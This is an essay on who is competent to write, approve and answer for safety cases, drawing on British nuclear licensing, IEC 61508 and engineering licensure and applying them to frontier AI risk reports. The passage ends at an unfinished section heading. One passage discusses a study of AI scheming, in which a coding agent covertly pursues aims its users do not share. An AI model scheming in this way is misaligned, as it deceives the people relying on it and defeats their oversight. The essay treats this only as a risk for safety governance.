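# Who is competent to write a safety case, and who answers for it: established engineering and frontier AI

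## Who writes, approves and answers for a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and petrochemical installations write safety cases because regulators will not license them otherwise. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, now publish documents with much the same purpose, which is to persuade readers that the risk from a model is acceptable.

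A British company with a nuclear site licence has to show that the people who write its safety cases are competent to write them. *Training and Assuring Personnel Competence* (2022), a guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, includes safety case authors, along with directors, managers and designers, among those who may never touch the plant but whose poor work can leave a hidden weakness in it. The British nuclear industry calls someone who has been shown to be competent a suitably qualified and experienced person, or SQEP. There seems to be no comparable published requirement for the people who write a frontier AI company's risk documents. The companies may well have internal standards for who writes what, but outsiders cannot hold them to standards they haven't published.

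ONR uses the International Atomic Energy Agency's definition of competence, which is the ability to apply skill and knowledge to do a job well and to an established standard. ONR adds experience and attitude to skill and knowledge. The person must also have demonstrated the ability, and inspectors who follow ONR's *Licence Condition 12* ask a licensee how it establishes that people are competent before they start work.

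### Claims, arguments and evidence

ONR wants readers to be able to trace a safety case from its claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim is a verifiable assertion about the plant. *Safety cases*, ONR's guidance for its inspectors since June 2026, gives the example that reactor fuel stays intact, and so retains its radioactive fission products, both in normal operation and in the faults that the designers anticipate. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. For the fuel, the argument might be that the metal cladding fails only above a certain temperature and that no anticipated fault heats it that far. The evidence would then include calculations of the temperature in each fault, reports validating the computer code used for those calculations, laboratory tests on the cladding and the operating record of similar fuel.

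The safety case for a real plant consists of many documents. An overall safety report is usually at the top, with reports on individual facilities below it, and analyses and records below those. In ONR's sample hierarchy, the bottom layer includes records of SQEP appointments, so staff competence is part of the evidence.

Two further features separate a safety case from a file of good test results. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is not. They also insist that the argument address outcomes, not just the process, so a developer who shows that it ran all the recommended tests must still explain why passing them makes the system safe enough.

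In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan date the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In the rest of the energy industry, and in petrochemicals and transport, safety had traditionally meant following design rules. A series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to complain that these rules did not make companies examine their own hazards, and safety cases spread as the alternative. Defence, aerospace, healthcare, car making and high-rise building have since adopted them. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do.

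### Five jobs behind one signature

A safety case tends to reach the person who decides as a finished document with a signature on it, and that signature can stand for several quite different kinds of work. Inspectors using ONR's *LC 14*, the January 2026 guide to how licensees produce safety documents, may interview authors, verifiers, independent reviewers and owners separately. With the manager who gives approval, that makes five jobs:

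- The author builds the argument and assembles the evidence for it.
- The checker goes over the author's work and asks whether the author has identified the hazards properly, made acceptable assumptions and used recognised methods.
- The independent assessor, who belongs neither to the group that wrote the case nor to the group that runs the plant, judges whether the case holds.
- The owner is the manager with direct responsibility for safety, who must understand the case and keep it valid for as long as the plant relies on it.
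- The approver gives the sign-off, the recorded act by which a named person accepts the document and so permits the activity to go ahead.

How much of this process a document goes through depends on its safety significance. ONR wants licensees to grade significance by the potential hazard, including the hazard if someone has done the work badly, rather than by the estimated risk. That seems right, since the risk estimate comes from the case that the reviewers are supposed to question. In the highest categories, a full independent assessment may follow the peer review, and the case then goes to the licensee's nuclear safety committee for advice. In every category, managers of suitable rank must approve the document before the activity starts.

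Writing a safety case and assessing one call for different abilities. An author needs to know the system as people actually use it, and the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft went wrong for lack of this knowledge. After a Nimrod was lost over Afghanistan in 2006 with 14 service personnel aboard, Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, described how owners routinely bought poor safety cases of this sort from consultants who might never have seen the aircraft type. In some instances the consultants' secretaries had prepared them. An assessor needs to be good at finding faults. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York whose work Haddon-Cave endorsed, warned that organisations too often have people who can write a case but nobody who can challenge one.

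Owners can contract out the analysis, but ONR still expects them to understand the case, its assumptions and its limits well enough to act on it. Software may now do part of the author's job as well. Under the June 2026 guidance, a safety case should disclose any use of AI, including for drafting text or compiling arguments, and the licensee is responsible for making sure the result is fit for use.

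The legal duty to have an adequate safety case rests with the dutyholder, and none of these five people takes it on simply by holding the job. The dutyholder is the organisation that the law makes responsible for safety, which on a nuclear site is the licensee. A company may call one of its managers the "safety case owner", but ONR is clear that this does not transfer the legal responsibility.

### Answerable to whom

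A person is personally accountable for a decision when they must explain it and can suffer consequences for it. These consequences can come from three sources.

An employer can reprimand, demote or dismiss an employee. It knows the work and can act quickly, but it decides what counts as a mistake. A company that badly wanted to launch a product has little reason to punish the manager who allowed the launch.

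A professional body keeps a register of people who have met its entry standard, and it can remove a member for misconduct or incompetence even if the member's employer is satisfied. Where the law reserves work for registered people, as it does in medicine, anyone removed from the register loses the right to practise. Machine-learning researchers do not need to be on a register.

Courts can impose fines or prison sentences. Britain's offence of corporate manslaughter, created by a 2007 Act, applies only to organisations. It covers deaths that follow a gross breach of an organisation's duty of care in which senior management's failings played a substantial part. Prosecutors can still charge individual directors and managers with health and safety offences or gross negligence manslaughter, as ONR points out in its guidance on safety leadership.

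A person may be answerable in one of these ways and not in the others. A chartered engineer who writes part of a nuclear safety case as a consultant answers to a professional body, but the licensee cannot dismiss them because it does not employ them. An AI executive who approves a model's release answers to a board, and perhaps one day to a court, but belongs to no professional body that could strike them off.

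Being answerable for a decision also does not make someone competent to judge the safety argument behind it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of RobotCorp, an invented company whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants a frontier AI coding agent to write code for its products, and the danger under study is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its users do not share. Part of the paper's argument draws on a Google DeepMind safety case about scheming. The researchers who wrote that safety case presumably know the subject far better than anyone at RobotCorp, but nobody would ask them to explain why RobotCorp let the agent write code for its robots. RobotCorp's own decision-maker will have to explain that if a robot injures somebody, and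 may be unable to tell whether the argument about scheming is sound.

Barrett and colleagues think this gap is growing. A good safety case used to be decent evidence that its makers understood the system, but pressure to release quickly has reduced scrutiny, and AI tools can now produce a coherent-looking case that no human has thought through. Their remedy is a "Personal Understanding Statement", in which the decision-maker claims to understand enough to take the decision and supports the claim by showing that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. The decision-maker also lists what they do not understand and says whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues have devised tests for these abilities but have not yet tried them out.

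### What frontier AI companies publish

AI companies publish several kinds of document about risk, and they use the names rather loosely.

A system card describes an AI system's properties and risks, and usually comes out with the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats "model card" as an earlier name for what is often the same thing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model released with two levels of safeguards, describes the evaluations Anthropic ran before deployment. A nuclear engineer would class much of the content of such a card as evidence.

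A risk report also includes a conclusion. Anthropic published one in February 2026 that assessed how far its AI systems pose catastrophic risk, given what they can do and how the company contains them. In April it published a report on a model called Mythos Preview and judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models". This is the kind of top-level claim that heads a safety case, and the report supports it with reasoning and test results. According to the blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August 2026 edition covers, for each type of risk, the threat, the models concerned, their capabilities and behaviour, the mitigations and the risk that remains.

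A system card, risk report or safety case counts as a frontier AI risk document when a developer uses it to argue that the risk from its most capable models is acceptable.

A safety framework is a policy that applies to every frontier model a company builds. It typically names the dangerous capabilities to test for, sets thresholds and lists the protections a model needs once it crosses one. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

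These frameworks are voluntary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they vary considerably in scope and enforceability, they usually lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power, and there is no standardised external audit of whether a company has followed its own. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer that has followed its framework must still justify the framework by explaining why a model below the thresholds is safe enough to deploy. To illustrate a numerical limit, they call a risk unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more. That still leaves open who is competent to defend such a figure and who is competent to accept it.

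There are four main views. The nuclear industry's view is that the employer must show that each author is competent for the role, whatever degrees or professional titles the author holds. Others want a named professional to sign, so that a body outside the company can end that person's right to practise if the work is bad. Frontier AI companies work on the principle that the people who build a model understand it best and should write about its risks, while executives decide whether to accept those risks. The fourth view is that the authors' credentials matter less than whether competent people with no stake in the conclusion have examined the argument and looked for flaws.

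## The employer must show that its authors are competent: nuclear licensing and IEC 61508

People are competent at particular tasks. An engineer who can calculate how fast reactor fuel heats up after a pump fails may not know how long an operator takes to notice the alarm, and a safety case for that fault depends on both. A degree or professional title is evidence that its holder once reached a general standard, but not that they can write this safety case for this plant. The employer is much better placed to judge that, because it knows what the job involves and sees the person's work. It can also hold back the parts they are not ready for.

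The employer also has to find out in advance whether its authors are competent, because experience will not reveal poor authors the way it reveals poor welders. A bad weld may leak the first time someone fills the pipe, but an author's bad assumption about a rare fault can remain in a safety case for decades, because nothing tests it until the fault happens.

The burden should also fall on the employer because some failures of competence can't be traced to any one person. ONR warns of "fault lines" where several people in an organisation have similar gaps in their knowledge. If ten otherwise competent authors all know little about human error, their safety cases will have the same gap, and checking each person's certificates won't reveal it. The employer chooses the authors, and it also decides how long they have to write and whether anyone listens to them.

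British nuclear licensing therefore requires the company to show that the people in each role are competent. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, takes the same approach in industries that have no equivalent of the nuclear site licence.

### Three licence conditions

Nobody may operate a nuclear installation in Great Britain without a licence from ONR, and ONR attaches a standard set of conditions to each licence. Three of these conditions determine who may write a safety case.

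Licence Condition 12 requires the licensee to ensure that only suitably qualified and experienced persons (SQEPs) perform duties that may affect the safety of operations on the site, or any duty that arises under the other conditions or the arrangements they require. Condition 14 requires arrangements for producing safety cases, so writing one is such a duty, even if the author works far from the plant. ONR adds that Condition 14 applies to the licensee and not just to the licensed site, so it also covers work done at a corporate headquarters or a design office.

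Condition 14 requires adequate arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases in every phase of an installation's life, from design to decommissioning. ONR expects those arrangements to specify the format, content and purpose of each safety document, the SQEPs responsible for producing and maintaining it, and the SQEPs who supervise the process.

Condition 36 concerns organisational capability. The licensee identifies every role that could affect safety and includes it in the "nuclear baseline", its demonstration that it has the structure, staff and competence to run the site safely. When a licensee reorganises, ONR expects it to work out what competences are needed during and after the change, and to show that the people affected are SQEP for their new roles. Directors and managers who approve reorganisations should also know about "organisational drift", the cumulative effect of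 successive changes. For example, five small reorganisations might each look harmless but together leave a site with only one person who understands its fault analysis.

The conditions apply in sequence. ONR describes how a licensee uses its Condition 36 arrangements to identify a role, its Condition 10 training arrangements to define what the role demands and prepare people for it, and its Condition 12 arrangements to keep out anyone who is not SQEP. If the company never identifies "safety case author" as a role that can affect safety, its arrangements under Conditions 10 and 12 will not cover that role.

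### From a role to a competent person

ONR's inspectors judge safety cases against the Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs). The 2014 edition sets out a sequence for establishing competence: analyse the job, identify the competences it requires, work out who needs what training, deliver the training, formally assess the people, and evaluate whether the training worked. The sequence applies to contractors as well as employees, and ONR expects licensees to analyse roles all the way up to the board.

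Job analysis breaks a role into tasks and identifies what a person must know and be able to do for each. For a safety case author, the tasks might include finding the faults that matter, judging whether a computer code is valid for those faults, getting operators to describe honestly how they use the equipment, and writing a case that a shift manager can act on. ONR also wants the analysis to cover less tangible abilities, such as decision making, communication and readiness to challenge. Analysts normally draw on the existing safety case, procedures and operating experience. For a new facility, which has no operating experience, they have to rely more on expert judgement, simulation and desk-top exercises. An AI company that wanted to define the competence needed to write a risk report would have to start the same way.

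The licensee then compares the person's skills with what the role requires and trains them in whatever they lack. It can waive part of the training for someone who already has the skill, but ONR expects it to keep waivers to a minimum and still assess the person to the same or an equivalent standard.

Attending the course does not make someone competent, and ONR treats assessment as a separate step. It asks that assessment be valid (it predicts performance in the real job), as objective as possible, and reliable (a repeat would give much the same result). For example, a written test may be a fair way to check whether someone understands heat transfer, but it is a poor way to check whether they can work a remote manipulator arm. By the same reasoning, a quiz on the format of safety cases would be a poor test of whether an author can spot a missing hazard. A better test would be to give the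 author a flawed case and see what they find. Ideally, the assessor is someone other than the trainer.

A person can also be competent for only part of a role. ONR describes a control and instrumentation engineer who may work on most instruments but not on guard lines, the circuits that trigger a reactor's protection, until confirmed as SQEP for them. A licensee could treat a new author similarly, with supervised work on minor modifications first and cases for major hazards later. Competence also fades as people forget tasks they seldom do, pick up shortcuts, or return from a long absence to a plant that has changed. The licensee therefore has to reassess them, and more often where the role matters more to safety.

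Condition 6 requires records of all this. They should let the licensee and the regulator trace who received what training and whether they passed, and ideally warn them before someone's competence goes out of date.

Contractors write many nuclear safety cases. ONR holds both the contractor and the licensee responsible for verifying that contract staff are competent, but the licensee has ultimate responsibility. The licensee can either assess the contractor's staff itself or check that the contractor's own system is good enough, auditing it if necessary. Relying on the contractor's system suits cases where the contractor was hired for expertise that the licensee lacks. Even then, the licensee must remain an "intelligent customer", able to tell when it needs work done, specify that work and judge the result. Inspectors can ask how the licensee assesses safety case contractors before, during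 and after the job.

British construction law puts a duty on whoever takes a job as well as on whoever gives it. Under regulations that ONR lists alongside Condition 12, a designer or contractor must not accept an appointment to a project without the skills, knowledge and experience to carry it out. Condition 12 itself puts a duty only on the licensee, though ONR wants licensees to encourage staff and contractors to speak up when they doubt their own readiness.

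The licensee must also individually appoint the people who control or supervise the operations that matter most to safety as "duly authorised persons". ONR expects a challenging assessment by people who are themselves SQEP, a current appointment letter stating any limits, an entry in a register, and periodic reauthorisation. A safety case author does not normally need this status, because the author does not control or supervise these operations. But a duly authorised person must know the plant's safety case well enough to keep operations within it, so they are one of the author's most important readers.

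### What the regulator does and does not check

ONR looks for confidence that the licensee has effective arrangements and follows them. It does not examine or certify safety case authors itself, although in some countries the nuclear regulator authorises individuals such as reactor desk engineers. ONR can require a licensee to submit parts of its arrangements for approval, after which the licensee cannot alter them without ONR's consent.

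The one exception is that if ONR notifies the licensee that it considers a duly authorised person unfit, the licensee must make sure that the person stops acting in that capacity. Condition 12 gives ONR no such power over a safety case author.

ONR does not certify authors because the licensee cannot delegate its responsibility for safety. If ONR did, a licensee whose safety case turned out to be wrong could cite the certificate in its defence. The drawback is that nobody outside the company has to judge whether a given author is competent.

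ONR does get indirect evidence of competence, because its specialists assess many of the safety cases. Before inspecting a licensee's arrangements under Condition 14, inspectors should talk to the specialists who have assessed its submissions, and ONR tells inspectors to let any persistent shortcomings shape the inspection. A bad safety case is therefore evidence about the licensee's system for ensuring that authors are competent. This evidence arrives only after the author has finished, but it comes from the work itself, and the licensee cannot produce it by filling in a form.

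### One modification, from author to approval

Suppose that an operator now starts a back-up cooling pump by hand after a loss of normal cooling, and the licensee wants a programmable controller to detect the loss of flow and start the pump instead. Condition 22 covers modifications to an existing plant and requires adequate documentation to justify their safety.

Someone first has to grade the safety significance of the change. The grader needs to understand that a badly designed or installed controller might let the fuel overheat, because a modification placed in a low category avoids much of the later scrutiny. Wrongly choosing a low category also removes the reviewers most likely to notice the mistake.

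To build the argument, the author then has to know which faults can stop the normal flow, how long the fuel can go without cooling, and how programmable controllers fail. They also have to talk to the people who work with the pump. The maintenance team might, for example, isolate the flow sensor for an hour each month to calibrate it, leaving the new controller without a flow reading. An author working only from drawings would miss this. If a contractor supplies the author, someone at the licensee must know enough to ask about the sensor.

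Suppose the author also claims that, if the controller fails, an operator will start the pump by hand within forty minutes. ONR expects licensees to turn such claims about human performance into competence requirements, to train people extensively for the tasks that significant claims depend on, and to confirm that they can do them. The modification also makes competence harder to maintain, because operators who no longer start the pump routinely will get worse at it. An author who does not know this may claim a manual back-up that would not work in practice.

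The checker must know enough about both cooling and software to redo the important steps, so the case may need two checkers. It probably also goes to an independent assessor and the nuclear safety committee, given the possible damage to the fuel.

The owner is likely to be the manager who runs the facility. They do not have to repeat the heat calculations, but they have to understand what they must now do to comply with the case, such as limiting how long the plant runs with the controller out of service. They should also make sure that the change does not undermine other safety cases, as it might if another facility on the site uses the same electrical supply as the pump.

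Finally, a manager approves the document. This is a duty under the licensee's Condition 14 arrangements, so on a plain reading of Condition 12 the manager must also be SQEP, whatever their rank. The manager most needs the ability to recognise a case that does not justify the modification, and the standing to send it back.

The licensee still needs competent people after the work is approved. Condition 21 requires it to appoint a SQEP to control, witness, record and assess the commissioning tests. If the pump takes longer to start than the author assumed, that person must recognise that the safety case is wrong. The operators need training on the new controls before they use them, and Condition 28 requires the pump to be maintained under an appointed SQEP.

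Condition 12 does not require any of these people to hold a particular degree or professional registration. The licensee may decide that the author should be a chartered engineer, but it would still have to show that this engineer can write this case.

### Why an owner cannot be a figurehead

ONR's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) stated that "Ownership is not a 'figure head' role." A company could not put a senior name on a safety case and leave the understanding to consultants. The owner had to understand both the case and the plant's operations, and for a working facility the owner belonged in operational line management.

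A safety case sets limits, and somebody has to notice when the plant approaches one. A manager who does not know that the pump's safety case assumes a working flow sensor will see no problem in postponing the sensor's repair until next month. The consultant who wrote the case would see the problem, but left when the contract ended.

In June 2026 ONR replaced that guide (NS-TAST-GD-051) and a separate one on periodic safety reviews with the shorter NS-TAST-GD-001. The new guide drops the phrase about figureheads but keeps its substance. ONR also expects owners to be able to use the case to manage safety, and to involve its users in preparing it. According to the revision note, the standards expected of safety cases have not fundamentally changed, apart from new high-level guidance on the use of AI.

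The owner of a safety case can change. A project team might own the case while it designs a facility, then pass it to the operators once the facility runs. ONR wants responsibilities to be formally handed over and accepted, because otherwise there may be a period when neither the designers nor the operators think the case is theirs. Some licensees also appoint a "process owner", who looks after the company's method of producing safety cases. The manager of a reactor can say whether the case for that reactor is sound, but the process owner is the person to ask why the same fault keeps appearing in different cases.

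The SAPs are under revision too, and in July 2026 ONR published a draft to replace the 2014 edition. ONR invited comments until 18 September and set a target of December 2026 for the final version (*Safety assessment principles consultation 2026*, 2026). The consultation document lists clearer safety case ownership among the changes and stresses that safety cases are primarily for operators, not regulators (ONR, 2026).

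The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), makes modest changes to the wording on ownership. It moves ownership from the eighth safety case principle to the second, and places authority for preparing, maintaining, implementing and reviewing the case with "competent persons with accountability for safety" inside the dutyholder's organisation. So the same people should be both competent and accountable, a combination that a figurehead lacks.

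Two smaller changes in the draft affect authors. The 2014 edition asks licensees to define the training and qualifications for formal roles in the safety case process, so that the people in them are SQEP. The draft's much shorter principle on producing safety cases omits this. The omission probably makes little practical difference, because Condition 12 still applies, but the principle no longer reminds inspectors to ask about training and qualifications. The draft also calls for disclosure where AI has had "a substantial influence over content or analysis", which looks like a somewhat higher threshold than the June guide's.

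### IEC 61508: competence without a licence

Outside nuclear licensing, many companies that build hazardous equipment follow IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions. A typical example is a controller that shuts down a chemical process when the pressure gets too high. The standard covers such a system from the first hazard analysis to its removal, and Part 1 contains the general requirements, including those on people.

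The first edition of Part 1, from 1998, required management to have procedures for ensuring that people were competent to carry out the activities they were accountable for. But it described what competence involved only in an informative annex, which set out what people "should" have.

The 2010 edition moved this material into the body of the standard and changed "should" to "shall". An organisation that claims to comply must have procedures to ensure that everyone with responsibilities in the life of the safety system, including managers and the people who verify and assess the work, has the training, technical knowledge, experience and qualifications their duties require. It must also keep that competence up to date, continue to assess it, and document it. An assessor could not fail a company for ignoring the earlier recommendation, but since 2010 a company without these procedures has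 not met the standard, even if its engineers are excellent.

IEC 61508 requires the organisation to consider a person's responsibilities and level of supervision when deciding what competence they need. It must specify competence more rigorously when the consequences of failure are greater, the design or its application is more novel, or the system's safety integrity level is higher. Safety integrity levels run from 1 to 4 and express how reliably a safety function must work. For a function that seldom has to act, level 1 allows an average of up to one failure in ten demands, while level 3 allows fewer than one in a thousand. The organisation must also consider how closely the person's past experience fits the task, and whether they know the application, the technology, safety engineering and the relevant law.

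Between the two editions, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general regulator of workplace safety, published *Managing Competence for Safety-Related Systems* (2007) with the Institution of Engineering and Technology and the British Computer Society. It describes how a company might do all this in practice, through a competence management system that it plans, designs, operates, audits and reviews. The company writes criteria for each role, assesses people against them, assigns responsibilities to match, and monitors their performance. The guidance extends this to suppliers and to the managers and assessors who run the system, because a company can put little trust in a judgement of competence from someone who could not do the job or recognise it done well.

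To see how the factors combine, suppose a chemical company has a reactor vessel that could burst if a reaction runs away. It wants a programmable system that detects the rise in pressure and cuts off the feed, and its hazard analysis calls for safety integrity level 3. One of its engineers has spent twelve years programming packaging lines with the same make of controller, and the company is considering asking her to write the safety requirements for the system and the argument that the design meets them.

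Her knowledge of the controller is an advantage, but the rest of her experience is a poorer match. A program that fails on a packaging line usually stops production and occasionally traps a hand behind a faulty guard, whereas a failure here could kill everyone in the building. She has never worked at level 3, where the standard calls for much stricter methods of specifying and verifying software. She also does not know the chemistry, so she could not tell whether the pressure rises over ten minutes or ten seconds, and the whole specification depends on that.

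She might have been the best person in the company for a level 1 interlock on a packaging line, so the company should not conclude that she is incompetent. Her degree and job title would be the same for either task, so they could not show whether she was competent for this one. The company could let her write and test the code under an engineer who has delivered level 3 systems, and give the safety requirements to someone who understands runaway reactions. It could then train her in hazard analysis, supervise her as she drafts the requirements for a less dangerous vessel, and assess her again.

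The factors are harder to apply to a frontier AI model. The more novel the system, the more competence its authors need and the more closely their past experience should fit the work, but nobody has long experience of arguing that a new kind of model is safe. A company can still write down what it thinks an author must know, record which parts nobody on its staff knows, and supervise or restrict the work accordingly. Hiring the cleverest people available does not justify declaring the role filled.

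### When proof of competence becomes paperwork

A company can satisfy this system without being competent, because records are easy to produce and inspect. A training database can show that a team has completed all its training even if the team would not recognise a bad safety argument. Once managers are held accountable for what the database shows, they will find ways to make the training appear complete.

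This has happened to safety cases themselves. Haddon-Cave found in the Nimrod review that audits tended to examine the process behind a safety case rather than its substance. The nuclear industry seems to have a similar problem. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026), which announced the June guide, presents the new guidance as part of an effort to make safety cases practical tools again rather than documents "produced primarily to satisfy regulatory process". If companies write safety cases to satisfy the regulator, they can surely fill in competence records for the same reason.

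The employer also has a conflict of interest. It writes the criteria and picks the assessors, but it needs the post filled, often by a date that a project manager has already promised. If the criteria leave out something important, authors can pass without it. For example, a licensee that doesn't check whether its authors understand how equipment ages can have complete competence records even if nobody on the team understands ageing.

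ONR's guidance does contain some defences. It suggests that inspectors look beyond the training file by walking round the plant with SQEPs and duly authorised persons, asking them to explain their roles, and comparing the answers with the written profiles. A conversation about one's own job is much harder to fake than a certificate. ONR also wants licensees to use evidence from incidents, inspections and performance at work to check whether training has changed what people do. Its example of failed training is a simulator course that teaches people to operate the simulator rather than the plant.

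These defences work better for operators than for authors. An assessor can set up a fault on the simulator and watch how an operator responds. An author's most important skill is to think of what everyone else has missed, and an assessor who has missed it too will not notice that the author left it out. Even for operators, ONR cites only modest research on methods of assessment. It mentions Swedish work that compared testing control room staff on specific events with testing their underlying competences, and reports only that the second approach had "perceived benefits".

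The objection is therefore right about what records can prove, but it does not justify doing without them. A company with no role profile for its authors has never had to say what they need to know, so an outsider has nothing to check. An outsider can at least criticise a poor profile. It is harder to decide who should do the checking, since the employer has an interest in approving its own staff and ONR does not judge authors individually.

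## A named, registered professional should sign

One remedy for the employer's conflict of interest is to require the signature of someone who also answers to a body outside the company.

Suppose a company plans to launch a product on Monday, and on Friday its safety engineer decides that the safety argument does not hold. If she is simply an employee, the company can overrule her or find a more agreeable colleague to approve the document. If the law forbids the launch without a registered engineer's signature, the company can still dismiss her, but it then has to find another registered engineer willing to risk their own career on an argument she has just rejected. She can also truthfully tell her manager that she is not allowed to sign, which is much easier than arguing about whose judgement is better.

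The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), which represents licensed engineers in the United States, thinks someone in the chain of decision should have both technical expertise and "a duty to safety that overrides all other considerations". NSPE's *Licensure Exemptions* (2023) argues that state law and enforceable rules of conduct impose this duty on licensed engineers. NSPE would naturally favour more licensing, but an employee whose only obligations are to the employer is in a weaker position to say no.

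The prospect of punishment may also make people read more carefully. Safehand is a British consultancy whose clinicians sign safety cases for health software. Its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) says that the need for a registered clinician's approval brings "a very personal sense of jeopardy" and makes clinicians think hard about a product whose risks look too high. This is a report from people who do the job, and better evidence on whether signatures change conduct is hard to find.

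This depends on two conditions. The law, or a standard with legal force, must require the signature, because otherwise the company can ignore a refusal to sign. The work must also be restricted to people on the register, or someone who has been struck off can carry on doing it. Few schemes meet both conditions throughout their industry.

### What chartered status does not confer

In Britain the obvious candidate is the chartered engineer. By law, only people on the register of the Engineering Council, the profession's regulatory body, may use the title. They register through a professional institution that the Council has licensed.

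The Engineering Council's *UK-SPEC competence table* (2020) lists five areas in which applicants must demonstrate competence: engineering knowledge, problem-solving, leadership, communication and professional commitment. Most of the material on safety is in the last area. A chartered engineer must understand the safety implications of their role, and must manage, apply and improve safe systems of work. They must also comply with a code of conduct, deal with ethical issues and keep their competence up to date. The table gives examples of evidence that an applicant might offer, such as a hazard identification system they developed, but these are only guidance. Somebody could meet the whole standard without ever having written or reviewed a safety case. The Council is redrafting the standard and plans to consult the public in early 2027, according to its *Standards Review 2026* (2026), but it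 has not yet approved any changes.

Chartered status carries no general right to sign anything. The Engineering Council's *Recognition in the UK* says that registration is desirable in many fields but not mandatory, and that in general anyone may practise as an engineer. The exceptions are mostly safety-related jobs, such as gas fitting, railway signalling, and the design and inspection of reservoirs, which a statute, regulation or industry standard reserves for approved people. The approval is usually specific to the job, so being chartered does not by itself qualify a radar designer to work on railway signalling.

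The professional institutions do discipline their members. In November 2026 the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) reported that it had suspended one member for two years and given another a severe reprimand, a warning and an order to retrain. Unlike a suspended doctor, a suspended engineer can still do any work that the law leaves open to everyone, though probably for fewer clients.

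If a frontier AI company asked a chartered engineer to sign its next risk report, the report would therefore have a signatory who had promised to follow a code of conduct and could be disciplined for breaking it. That would be of some value to readers, but the company could still release the model if the engineer refused to sign.

### The American seal and its exemptions

American states and Canadian provinces go further and license engineers. A candidate must meet education and experience requirements and pass an examination. GlobalSpec's *Career Success in Engineering* explains that in the United States, by law, only licensed professional engineers may be in responsible charge of an engineering project or offer engineering services directly to the public. Responsible charge means direct control and personal supervision of the work. Engineers put their personal seal on the drawings to show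 that they have exercised it.

The rules about the seal are meant to stop engineers from selling their signatures. PDHonline, a company that trains engineers, says the violations that lead to discipline include sealing inadequate designs and sealing work that the engineer neither supervised nor separately evaluated. An engineer who seals a finished document without doing either has broken the rules even if the document is correct.

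However, licensing laws have large exemptions. The best known is the industrial exemption, which generally lets a manufacturer's own employees design its products without a licence. NSPE's *After Tragedy, Calls to End License Exemption* counts 53 states and territories with an exemption of some kind, and 16 states that exempt public utilities.

The tragedy in that title happened in Massachusetts on 13 September 2018, while the utility Columbia Gas was replacing an old cast-iron main. The pressure regulators adjusted the gas supply using readings from sensing lines on the old main, and the work plans left out the step of moving those lines to the new pipe. When the crew shut off the old main, its pressure fell and the regulators let in more and more gas. The NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018) reports 131 damaged structures. The explosions and fires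 killed one person and injured at least 28, according to FBPE's *NCEES issues statement on NTSB gas explosion report*.

A field engineer without a licence had prepared the plans. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major pipeline accidents, said this was partly to blame, according to WGBH's *Transportation Safety Board Says Columbia Gas Could Have Prevented Merrimack Valley Fires* (2018). It urged Massachusetts to end the exemption and require a professional engineer's seal on such plans, and a year later it asked every state to do the same. CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* reported the complaint that all fifty states require a licence to cut hair, while 31 let people design gas systems without one. The figure of 31 is nearly twice NSPE's figure for utilities, presumably because the two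 counts cover different kinds of exemption.

A licensed engineer might not have remembered the sensing lines, since someone can hold a civil engineering licence without knowing where a particular utility has put its sensors. NSPE concedes that licensing cannot prevent every accident and that unlicensed engineers are not necessarily incompetent. The case for requiring a seal is that someone would have had to take charge of the whole plan, and would have had a personal reason to ask what else was connected to the old pipe.

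Not all engineers want the exemptions removed. In *Industrial Exemption* (2014), the public affairs arm of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) supported the exemption, with the endorsement of the chemical engineers' institute. It was prepared to reconsider if most licensing boards made it easy for engineers licensed in one state to work in another and set similar requirements for continuing competence. It also wanted any phase-out to be gradual, to protect the jobs of people already in charge of engineering work. A company that sells the same product everywhere has reason to share these practical objections to fifty separate licences.

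A frontier AI developer looks much like the manufacturers that benefit from the exemption, since its own staff build the product it sells. Even if a state decided that training a model counted as engineering, the people who write the risk report might well be exempt. Attempts to license software engineers have also had little uptake.

### Reservoir engineers

In England and Wales, the Reservoirs Act 1975 requires the owner of a large reservoir to employ civil engineers from panels that the government appoints. A panel engineer supervises the design and construction of a new reservoir and certifies that the owner may fill it. Panel engineers also inspect existing reservoirs periodically and report on what the owner must do to keep them safe.

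Appointment to a panel lasts five years, so an engineer must satisfy the appointing body each time to be reappointed. An engineer whose work is poor can lose the appointment but remain chartered. The panel system meets both conditions, because the owner needs the certificate and only a panel member can give it.

Reservoirs also resemble one another, and civil engineers have a long record of how dams leak, slip and overflow, so a panel can test candidates on these failures. A panel for frontier models would have much less to test candidates on.

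### The clinical safety officer

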